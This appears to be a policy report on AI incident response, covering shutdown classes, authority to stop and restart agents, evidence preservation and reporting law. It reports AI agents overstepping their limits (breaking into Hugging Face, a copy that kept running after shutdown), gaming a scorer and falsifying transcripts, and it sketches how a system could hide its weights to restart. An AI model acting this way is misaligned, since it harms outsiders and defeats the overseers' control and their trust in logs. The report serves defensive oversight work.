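| 0 | At most about one data centre | Automatic kill switches, compulsory human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Substantial limits on critical infrastructure | Splitting up national networks, emergency limits on computing power | Shutting down networks, denying computing power |
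| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |

Nearly everything on the S0 to S4 scale falls into Class 0, including an S4 halt that a company can carry out alone. Gruetzemacher expects a large jump from Class 0 to Class 1, because an incident that has outgrown one data centre has probably spread to many. Class 1 also assumes that the AI system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach. If the system has spread to people's home computers, closing data centres may not be enough.

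Whether an incident was accidental or adversarial matters most when people want to lift containment. Lifting it quickly is fine after an accident, but gives an adversarial system a second chance. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides its weights across thousands of consumer devices, with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when containment relaxes. This is speculative, but an ordinary agent could leave behind a scheduled task that does much the same on one server. Until an operator has good evidence that an incident was accidental, it should follow the stricter rules for lifting containment in adversarial cases.

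### Automatic measures in the gravest class

Gruetzemacher raises the objection that a false alarm would do too much harm if drastic shutdowns were automated. The objection applies to Class 2, because shutting down power and production would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

His conclusion seems right, but the harm from a false alarm doesn't establish it, because the loss that a shutdown might prevent is also enormous. With a sensor that never misses a real takeover and gives one false alarm a century, about 1 alarm in 100 is real if the chance of a takeover is 1 in 10,000 each year. A shutdown that kills 1 million people, but saves 1 billion if the alarm is real, is worthwhile when the chance of a real alarm is above 1 in 1,000, so shutting down automatically is justified. If the shutdown kills 100 million, the chance has to be above 1 in 10, and the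 automatic rule is no longer justified.

These figures are invented, and nobody could replace them with real ones. No such takeover has ever happened, so there are no past cases to show how often the sensor would be wrong. A country also can't rehearse a long shutdown of its power and food supply the way a company can test its own halt at a quiet time. Anyone who learnt how to trigger an automatic shutdown, including the AI system, could use it as a weapon.

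Gruetzemacher makes an exception for cases in which people can no longer carry out containment themselves. This is awkward because a system dangerous enough to justify Class 2 is also the most likely to have cut off the people who would authorise it. Requiring several independent warning signs, as well as silence from everyone in authority, would at least make false alarms much rarer.

This is not an argument against automatic halts at S4. A Class 2 breaker is dangerous because of the effects of the shutdown, regardless of how severe the incident is, whereas an S4 halt stops only the operator's own copies of a model. An operator whose model helps run a power grid, however, needs a safe fallback before it automates any halt.

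### Stopping more than necessary

Often, how much people stop depends on how well they can see what went wrong. Japan's AI Safety Institute defines observability as how far people can follow, in real time, the basis for an AI system's decisions, its internal state and the data passing through it. It defines controllability as how well people can limit the system's effects to suit the situation.

People need to control a system to stop it from doing damage, and they need to observe it to find the part at fault so that they don't have to stop everything. Suppose a company has 40 customer-service agents that use eight collections of documents, with five agents to each collection, and someone has tampered with one collection. If the logs show which documents each agent read, the company can disconnect that collection and leave 35 agents working. Without those logs, it has to stop all 40.

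The institute gives a fictional example in which an attacker plants text in a company's FAQ, and its call-centre AI starts telling customers that all returns are free. The model's developer and the firm that adapted it both report that their parts are working normally. Unable to find the fault, the company suspends the AI altogether. With better monitoring, the system would have switched to a backup copy of the FAQ and kept answering calls. The example shows how a company can shut down more than it needs to, but it isn't evidence of how often that happens. The AI Safety Institute also says in a summary that the guide is not a list of best practices.

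The guide recommends containing the smallest possible unit, such as one data source or one outside service. That suits a tampered document, but it's risky with an agent that finds ways around limits, because responders may underestimate how far it got. If responders doubt that an alarm is real, they should order only a narrow stop. Once they know something serious has happened but not how far it spread, they should stop everything the agent could have reached, then release each part as they find evidence that it's unaffected.

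The institute hopes that an AI "incident judge" will eventually work out the cause of an incident and choose the smallest stop that would contain it. This would be fast, but the judge might miss the same problems as the faulty agent or be misled by its explanations. A company could let the judge widen a stop but require a person to narrow one.

### Who may stop an agent, and who may restart it

The division of authority in the table fits the earlier rules for raising and lowering a level. Like the scale, the table is an illustration.

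| Role | May stop | May lift |
|---|---|---|
| Software trigger | Whatever the trigger names | Nothing |
| Outside evaluator | Nothing directly, but may raise the level | Nothing |
| Any employee | One agent, and may raise the level | Nothing |
| On-call engineer | Anything, including all copies and training | Nothing |
| Team lead | The team's own agents | S1 stops |
| Incident commander | Anything | S2 stops, with a written reason |
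| Senior commander | Anything | S3 stops, if someone outside the team agrees |
| Chief executive or deputy | Anything | S4 stops, with a written finding from outside the team |

Someone who can't stop anything directly can still force a halt by raising the severity level. If an outside evaluator raises an incident to S4, the on-call engineer has to carry out the S4 halt. Whoever raises a level should have to name the criterion that the event appears to meet, so that no one can shut down the business over a vague worry.

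Restarting an agent is harder than stopping it because stopping it wrongly usually loses the company some hours of work, while restarting it wrongly may repeat the incident. The engineer who stopped the agent can't restart it alone, because colleagues would soon learn to pressure her to do so.

The US agencies leave the final decision to senior leaders, who should be comfortable with the risk before an organisation begins or restarts a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. National Law Review adds that one risk assessment can cover several runs, so executives needn't study every restart separately.

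The weakness of this advice is that a halt also hurts senior leaders most, so their approval should be necessary but not sufficient. If the person outside the team finds that a check has failed, the chief executive should be able to order work to fix the failure but not to overrule the finding.

A company that rents its model has less authority than the table implies. It can stop its own agents, but only the developer can halt the model for everyone. The developer may also withdraw the model without asking, so the company needs a fallback for any work that can't wait.

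### The AI Kill Switch Act

A proposed US law, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also let the government order a stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

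Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the required abilities, which resemble the measures at the start of this section: blocking suspicious accounts, restricting users, reducing computing power, disabling individual capabilities, refusing new requests and shutting the model down completely. Any order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The company would carry it out, because the bill gives officials no direct access to its servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operational records. Officials could check compliance through audits and inspections.

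Several of the bill's triggers don't require harm. The government could act if a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitors or gained unauthorised access to its own weights, all of which would be S3 or S4 on this report's scale. It could also act if unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

Other wording is much looser. The Straits Times' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers* reports that the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend. An agent that deletes the wrong folder could arguably meet that definition, so its scope would depend heavily on the official applying it.

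The bill's coverage may be too narrow to serve its purpose. Anadolu reports that it would generally apply to a system only if its development used more than $100 million of computing power and the company offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Lieu and Moran announced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had caused the Hugging Face breach during a security test. An unreleased model being tested by its developer has no outside users or revenue, so the bill might not cover the kind of incident that prompted it.

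A government order would also be too slow as a first response, since officials would have to learn about the incident, consult each other and decide that it qualified. The power to issue one would be more useful against a company that had seen the danger and refused to stop.

### Preserving the evidence first

After a stop, responders should preserve the evidence on affected machines before wiping or rebuilding them, though they shouldn't delay containment to do it. Engineers will want to wipe the machines and get back to work, but this may destroy the only evidence of what the agent did and whether a restart is safe.

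An AI system's abnormal behaviour is hard to reproduce, as the AI Safety Institute notes, so engineers who lose the record of it can't rely on getting another by running the agent again.

National Law Review lists what the US agencies want operators to keep, as far as the investigation needs it:

- the model's weights and intermediate checkpoints
- the environments in which the agent worked
- sandbox and network logs
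- the actions and tool calls that a control rejected

Rejected actions are easy to overlook, but a log that omits them may show the fifth method the agent tried and none of the first four. Investigators need the exact weights because a developer may have updated the model by the time they test it. The environment may hold files that the agent wrote for itself or for other agents.

The order of containment steps affects what evidence survives. Switching off a machine erases its working memory, which may contain the agent's current instructions and keys. If the situation allows, responders can cut the network connection, pause the machine, and copy its memory and disk before shutting it down. They should cancel any stolen keys immediately, since this destroys no evidence.

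Keeping evidence creates security and privacy risks. Anyone who gets a copy of the model that misbehaved can run it, so the preserved model belongs in offline storage that no single person can open. Logs may contain customers' private data. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the agencies' recommendations with their own deletion schedules and privacy duties before an incident occurs.

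Outside parties need to keep their own logs, often for longer than they expect. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm another involving its Gemini model.

### Checks before restart

The seventh of the agencies' ten practices covers restart. As National Law Review summarises it, the operator should:

1. Rebuild from verified versions of the weights, harness code, software images and tool settings.
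2. Patch or report any vulnerability that the agent exploited.
3. Confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work.
4. Verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
5. Record the decision to restart and the remaining risk that the organisation accepts, and prepare a report on the incident.

The first step is difficult because the operator has to know which version is clean. If an agent planted a backdoor on the 10th and someone noticed on the 30th, last night's backup contains the backdoor too. The operator has to restore the version from the 9th and lose three weeks of changes, or check those changes one by one.

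The third step matters because shutdown mechanisms do fail, as OpenAI's automatic stop did in September 2026. The test should involve stopping a real agent and checking a separate record to confirm that its activity has ended.

Replaying the recorded actions against the new controls can show that a filter now blocks a particular command, but a live agent might respond to the block by trying something else. Engineers should also have people or other models look for other ways to get the same result. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI systems for such tests only where actions outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems.

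Incidents during training need an extra precaution, which the agencies call "training-safe recovery". The recovery shouldn't reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Suppose an agent got a high score by breaking out of its test environment, and training then adjusted the weights to make that behaviour more likely. Resuming from the latest checkpoint would keep that adjustment. The developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, but it also has to fix the environment, or the agent may learn to break out again.

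Restarting gradually makes sense even after all the checks. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing systems back in a "safe mode" for diagnostics until people have fully verified that the threat is gone. A company could restart one agent without network access, then a few with limited access, then the rest. This limits the damage if the repair was wrong, but a trial without problems is weak evidence that the repair worked, because a rare fault may not show up in a few hundred runs.

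Investigators sometimes do not find the cause of an incident. In that case, it would be better to allow a restart under tighter limits, such as no outside access and a person approving each sensitive action. Barring any restart until the cause is found would tempt investigators to settle for a plausible story. The written record of the remaining risk should state plainly that the cause is unknown.

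## Who must be told at each level, and how soon

A severity level alone can't determine whether a company must report an incident to a government, because the laws that require reports have their own definitions. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff first set an incident's severity under an internal plan whose definitions are "optimized for operational decision-making". They then analyse separately whether any law requires a report.

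If every S3 automatically led to a letter to a regulator, people would start finding reasons to call incidents S2. Keeping severity levels separate from legal reporting duties removes that incentive, but somebody then has to check whether the law requires reporting each incident, including ones that look minor.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

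- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider has at most two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report any other reportable incident. Before telling the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. A company that uses somebody else's high-risk system must inform the provider immediately, then the authorities. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

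Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty since 2 August 2025 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, sets deadlines for these reports. It uses the same limits of two, ten and fifteen days, and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. These include cases where a thief or the model itself copies the model's weights out of the company.

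California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
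- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

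If such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's definition of a reportable incident but allows only 72 hours to report one.

The table applies these rules to some invented events, assuming that each law covers the company and the system involved.

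| Level | Event | EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | EU Code of Practice (duty since August 2025) | California SB 53 (since January 2026) | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | The file system stops an agent from opening the payroll folder | No report | No report | No report | No report |
| S1 | An agent deletes a colleague's folder, and he restores it | No report | No report | No report | No report |
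| S2 | A hiring tool unlawfully rejects six women, and the company reconsiders them | 15 days | 15 days | No report | No report |
| S3 | An agent posts a harmless message on an outside site | No report | No clear category | No report | No report |
| S3 | A wrong dose puts a patient in hospital | 15 days | 15 days | No report | No report |
| S3 | An agent deceives its developer and switches off a monitor | No report | 5 days if it is a serious security breach | 15 days if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same condition |
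| S4 | A thief copies a model's weights, with no known harm | No report | 5 days | No report | No report |
| S4 | A wrong dose kills a patient | 10 days | 10 days | No report | No report |
| S4 | An agent that nobody can stop seriously injures someone | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |

The unfair hiring decisions are only an S2 but require a report in Europe, while the stolen weights are an S4 and require none in California. A company that reported only events at S3 or above would therefore sometimes break the law. Its lawyers should check every event at S2 or above, and any lower one that involves personal data or somebody's rights.

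They also need to know when the company first learnt of the event. Responders should log that time, because legal deadlines generally run from around then, not from when investigators settle on a final grade.

Older laws that weren't written for AI also set deadlines. If an agent emails a customer list to strangers, EU data-protection law generally gives the company 72 hours to tell the regulator. The deadline is the same whether the agent acted alone or followed an attacker's hidden text.

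### Waiting for confirmed harm

Gomez and colleagues object that most legal triggers require confirmed harm, and the wording of the laws largely supports them. Under the AI Act, an incident must have led to one of the listed outcomes, although one of these, a breach of fundamental-rights duties, can occur before anyone is harmed. Three of SB 53's four incident definitions also require harm, and its 24-hour rule only speeds up the reporting of incidents that already qualify.

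The Code of Practice sets a five-day reporting limit for stolen weights whether or not anyone has misused them, so SB 53's deception clause is not the only existing trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm. But the Code is voluntary, and a developer that hasn't signed it can argue about what counts as a serious incident.

The Code also has no clear category for agents that affect outsiders without breaking in or hurting anyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the case of OpenAI's agents filling a German wiki doesn't fit cleanly under either security breaches or serious harm. On this report's scale, any unauthorised change to an outside website is at least an S3.

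California's deception clause can require a report before any harm occurs, but it leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. Even if an agent plainly lied to get round a monitor, the developer must decide whether the lie shows a "materially" higher catastrophic risk. A company that would rather not report can probably find an expert who thinks the lie doesn't meet that standard.

Alejandro Ortega proposed a different kind of trigger in 2025. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Ortega's version focuses on national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the safety case would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency.

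Suppose a safety case claims that agents in the test environment can't reach the internet. If an agent then gets a reply from an outside server, the claim is false and the developer must report it, even if the agent did nothing else. A trigger based on the safety case fits each system and applies to many S2 incidents that no law in the table covers. It also tells the government that a reason for allowing the system no longer holds, which is the news it most needs.

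The drawback is that the developer writes the claims. A company that promises "agents can't reach the internet" will have to report often, while one that promises "reasonable measures to limit internet access" may never have to. The proposal would work only if the agency could reject vague claims before release. If a developer claims in its safety case that agents try to escape in fewer than 2 per cent of runs, a single attempt doesn't weaken that claim, so it would have to report a change in the rate instead.

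### Thresholds that are too vague or too high

Gomez and colleagues also argue that some legal thresholds can't be measured. Besides the clause on fundamental rights, they point to "serious harm to a person's health", for which they say developers have no measurable standard.

This criticism seems only half right. EU medical device law has long treated hospital admission and permanent impairment as signs of serious harm, and a hospital could apply that test in minutes. A chatbot developer usually can't, because it doesn't know which of its users went to hospital. The main problem is missing information, which a more precise definition wouldn't supply. A developer could get more of it by giving doctors, relatives and users an easy way to report what happened.

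Gomez and colleagues think SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion miss moderate events, such as a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. This is a fair objection to part of the law. The thresholds apply only to the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, and one injury is enough if it results from stolen weights or the developer losing control of the model. But if a criminal uses a model that is working normally to attack a hospital and injures 20 patients, none of the four definitions applies.

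The two figures also fall at different levels on the MIT harm scale, where 51 casualties would be level 3, Substantial, and a loss of just over $1 billion would be level 4, Severe. A developer whose model caused $500 million of damage and injured nobody would not have to tell California, although the loss is well inside the Severe band.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to the financial sector since January 2025, takes a more graded approach. A bank must normally treat an incident as major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two of the moderate thresholds given earlier for clients affected, duration, member states and cost.

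Suppose an agent shows the wrong balance to 50,000 of a bank's 400,000 customers for 30 hours. The error affects 12.5 per cent of customers, above the 10 per cent limit, and lasts longer than the 24-hour limit. The incident therefore crosses two thresholds, and nobody has to decide whether it was "serious".

Under DORA, malicious, unauthorised access to a critical service is also enough on its own to make an incident major if it may lead to data losses. It isn't obvious whether an agent that nobody directed can be "malicious", so AI rules that borrow this test should drop the word.

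A bank must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the notice, and a final report normally within another month. The first notice can lack detail because the bank will correct it later. Under the Code of Practice, updates are similarly due at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution, but SB 53 has no comparable sequence of reports.

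DORA's numbers wouldn't transfer well to AI agents because most of them measure outages. An agent that copies itself to an outside server may affect no customers and cost nothing for weeks. AI law could usefully adopt DORA's combination of modest thresholds, a shortcut for dangerous events, and reports that become fuller as people learn more.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI set up a voluntary process for telling the public about misalignment, which it defines broadly as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced the process together with six reports. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. It had often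 waited until it could combine several cases or add them to a new model's documentation.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a case and ask for it to be made public, but technical staff decide, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. They look at what happened, what is still unknown and whether the case affected anyone outside the company. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that an employee who disagrees with a decision to withhold a case can appeal to senior leadership.

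The staff put each case on one of three tracks.

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, often involving third parties | No fixed time |

The tracks sort cases by how much work they need rather than by severity. An alarming incident with a simple cause could become public in little more than a week, while a mild but complicated one might take months. The slowest track will also tend to include the incidents that matter most to outsiders. The Korea Times reports that the breach of Hugging Face would have been on it.

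Delaying the full account of a break-in can be justified, because publishing the details before the victim has fixed the vulnerability would help the next attacker. This reason doesn't justify delaying the news that an incident happened. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, and it would be better to require this notice by a deadline. None of this should delay a private warning to the victim, which is part of the response to an S3 on the S0 to S4 scale.

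The framework goes further than the law in one respect, by covering less serious cases. In one of the six reports, a user asked a model for a source for its answer about the sizes of lakes. The model uploaded its own file to a public site so it could cite the file, and didn't tell the user. None of the laws above clearly requires a developer to report that. OpenAI says the framework favours openness when a case's importance is uncertain, and the company intends to publish some cases before explaining or fixing them.

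The main weakness of OpenAI's disclosure process is that it has no objective criteria yet for what to disclose. OpenAI wants to develop them with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. In the meantime, the people who decide and the senior leaders who hear appeals all work for the company that a disclosure may embarrass. Outsiders can't tell whether a month with few disclosures means that the models behaved well or that the staff set a higher bar for disclosure. Publishing the number of cases flagged, disclosed and withheld each month would help, without revealing their details.

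### Reporting to the US government

The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 include a voluntary federal reporting process. The Vanguard USA describes three parts. Operators should meet any existing legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They should share details of control incidents and near misses with two specialist centres, one at NIST and one at NSA. They should also inform the public where appropriate, "as early as feasible".

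An operator that stays silent about a control incident that isn't also a cybersecurity incident breaks no federal reporting rule under these practices. The word "feasible" also lets the operator decide when to disclose publicly, and companies have taken months in several of the 2026 cases. The agencies' definitions still improve on the state laws because they include events that have harmed nobody.

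According to MeriTalk, NIST's 2 November report on its May workshop includes plans to examine what information people need to share and report after an AI incident, and how existing guidance could cover technical evidence. Workshop participants recommended common formats for reports. Until those exist, two companies may describe the same kind of incident so differently that nobody notices the similarity. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI is separately working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

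When a company rents its model, the supplier may be the first to know that something went wrong. ExecutiveGov reports that the workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification. A customer could ask for a notification deadline in hours, a named contact, and notice of incidents at other customers that involved the same model. Without such terms, it may have to rely on the supplier's goodwill to learn of incidents.

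### Reports that nobody has to make

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against treating those three activities as one. Reporting means formally notifying an authority of an event that meets set criteria. Sharing is a continuing exchange of information among developers, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. Response means containing and resolving an incident.

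In March 2025, the Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and to use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no examples that an outsider could check.

It thinks near misses and other low-severity events should be shared voluntarily, because mandatory reporting of everything would bury the serious cases. Its members would have to write the reports, so they benefit from a narrower requirement. But the tens of thousands of cases under investigation in September would overwhelm any office that received each one separately.

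Gomez and colleagues favour mandatory reporting instead, because developers see most of the early warning signs and have little incentive to pass them on. A law could satisfy both concerns by requiring individual reports for S3 and S4 events and only monthly totals, grouped by cause, for S0 to S2. The authorities would then learn of a sudden rise in blocked attempts to copy weights without having to read a report on each one.

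The Forum also asks lawmakers to ensure that sharing information doesn't itself create a duty to report. Otherwise, companies will share less. The request is reasonable as long as the protection covers only the act of sharing. A company shouldn't be able to avoid a duty to report stolen weights by telling its competitors about the theft first.

Another of its concerns is that short deadlines produce unreliable reports when meeting them requires already knowing the cause. DORA's staged reports largely solve this. A first notice needs to include only what happened, when it happened, what the company has stopped and whom to call. An on-call engineer can supply that within an hour.

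### When a report should start an emergency

Telling a government about an S4 incident does little good if its officials don't know how to respond. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no consistent approach to escalation in developers' safety frameworks and no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found that governments and developers lacked a common framework for analysing such events.

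The laws described above have since settled some questions about whom to tell, but they don't set a point at which the authority receiving a report must treat it as an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act, which is still only a bill, would set conditions under which federal officials could order a shutdown. California's reports at least go to an office that handles earthquakes and wildfires. That office has experience acting on incomplete information, though probably little experience with AI agents.

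Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write clear escalation protocols and practise them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who disclose dangers. The exercises should include the authorities. A company that plans to call a government office during an S4 incident should test the number at night and check whether the person who answers can reach someone with the power to act.

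## Grading real incidents of 2026

Gomez and colleagues tested their escalation framework on ten real incidents, and say that nobody had tested escalation criteria for AI on real incidents before. They adapted the method from tabletop exercises, in which a security team talks through an attack without touching any computers. For each incident, they asked whether the framework would have escalated it, which criterion would have applied, and what evidence at the time would have supported the decision. They then changed details, such as how many countries the incident affected or whether the developer's data was available, to see when the answer changed.

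The incidents cover the four main risks in the EU's Code of Practice (weapons, hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control) and some newer problems, such as agents that interact with each other.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spies linked to China used Anthropic's coding agent to attack infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate | Harm added up across cases |
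| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Harm added up across cases |
| Russian campaigns mass-produced fake news with AI | Escalate | Shared cause, spread across borders, irreversible harm |
| A network of more than 280 websites planted Russian propaganda for chatbots to learn | Escalate | Shared cause, spread across borders, irreversible harm |
| Researchers got into Moltbook's exposed database | Alert | Near miss |
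| A coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code | Alert | Sign of a wider risk |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| An army reportedly used AI to pick targets | Discard | Existing rules exclude military use |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the shooting |

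Some of these outcomes don't fit the framework's own rules very well. The spying campaign "triggered immediate escalation", but the framework reserves that for help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control. A spy using a working model doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions. An incident with weak evidence of AI involvement should stay under assessment while somebody looks for more, but the assessors discarded the ricin plot. A developer could first have searched its logs for the suspects' conversations.

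Discarding the school shooting makes sense if the question is whether other countries should respond. A company would still want to investigate, because its systems had flagged the conversations and the alleged failure came after that.

### Why two harmful cases never reached level 4

The Grok images and the psychological harm from chatbots each reached level 3 in several categories of the MIT harm scale but level 4 in none, mainly because the level descriptions didn't cover distress, dependence or loss of dignity. Some chatbot users reportedly died or went to hospital, but level 4 for physical harm starts at about a hundred casualties. It is also hard to show that any one user would have stayed well without the chatbot.

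The framework's severity criterion requires level 4 or 5, so both incidents should have failed it. Gomez and colleagues nevertheless report that both passed once the assessors had grouped the individual cases, and they rate the images at level 4 to 5 in aggregate. The assessors seem to have escalated both incidents because they could see that the harm was severe. That was probably right, but the written criteria, applied strictly, would have missed both.

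The remaining evidence is thin. The two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database, so they are not fully separate tests. The framework's designers did the grading knowing how each incident had turned out. A framework that missed a fifth of the incidents it should escalate would still get five out of five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The paper acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently and recommends exercises with a wider group.

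The test was more useful for finding faults than for showing that the framework works. The same is true of the grades below.

### Five cases at three moments

The next table grades five incidents on the S0 to S4 scale. The grades are this report's own, and no company or agency has endorsed them. "First signal" means the earliest sign that staff saw or could have seen, and "confirmation" means when they knew what had happened. The last column is based on all information now public.

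| Case | First signal | Confirmation | Completed investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | S3 | S4 | S4 |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | S3 | S3, briefly S4 | S3 |
| An Anthropic model files 20 US visa applications | No grade | S3 | S3 |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false homicide tip | S3 | S3 | S3 |
| An OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | S1 | S3 | S3 |

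Four of the five incidents end up at S3, although they range from a large nuisance to a trivial one. This is partly because companies and journalists publicise incidents that affect outsiders, and partly because of a limitation of the scale.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

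Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but they thought the scorer would check how they had got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026), so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

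The first signal came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and instances of internet access that the company had not allowed. An incident is at least S2 if a sealed environment receives a reply from the internet. It is then raised to S3 until somebody has checked the outgoing traffic, since an agent that can reach the internet may have affected outsiders. A check would have found that on 26 May, agents in another training run used other people's exposed keys to create projects on Hugging Face's site, although OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

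On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using a software package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alarm can look like proof that the test is working.

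A hard trigger would have taken that decision away from them. The evening before, agents had obtained an administrator's key to the package server. When an agent uses a key nobody issued to it, the incident is an S2. The harness pauses the agent and the access system cancels the key, whatever the test is for.

By 4 July the agents had used the server so heavily that it crashed. Staff found administrator accounts that no person had created, took the server offline, cancelled the agents' keys and rebuilt the server. They resumed testing on 7 July, and within about a day agents were back on the internet by another route. On this scale the event was an S3 by 5 July because nobody had ruled out effects on outsiders. At that level, someone outside the team would have had to agree to the restart, and might have asked whether the agents had other routes to the internet.

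| Date | Condition | Trigger and floor | What the first action could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet from a sealed environment | Reply from the internet, S2 | That route out, but not the message board |
| 26 June | Agents obtain and use an administrator's key | Key that nobody issued, S2 | Eight days of control over the package server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Reply from the internet, S2 | The break-in, which began three days later |
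| 20 July | OpenAI can't be sure that every copy has stopped | Unconfirmed stop, S4 | A copy that ran until 29 July |

The incident was confirmed on 20 July, when OpenAI found that Hugging Face's investigators were looking at the same stolen keys. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. The incident was an S4 because nobody could say with confidence where the agents still had access or whether they had all stopped. OpenAI ended the tests on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything using that family of models, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

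The doubt about control was therefore justified, and the final grade stays at S4. Lowering an S4 requires evidence that control was never lost, and a forgotten copy suggests that it was. A grader could argue for S3 because the last copy was handling little traffic and OpenAI could stop it with its own tools, but those facts don't meet the requirement.

The logs are another reason to grade the incident at least S3. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, for example by making one command look like another, though always on a small scale. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. A responder who doesn't know which is right should treat the transcripts as unreliable.

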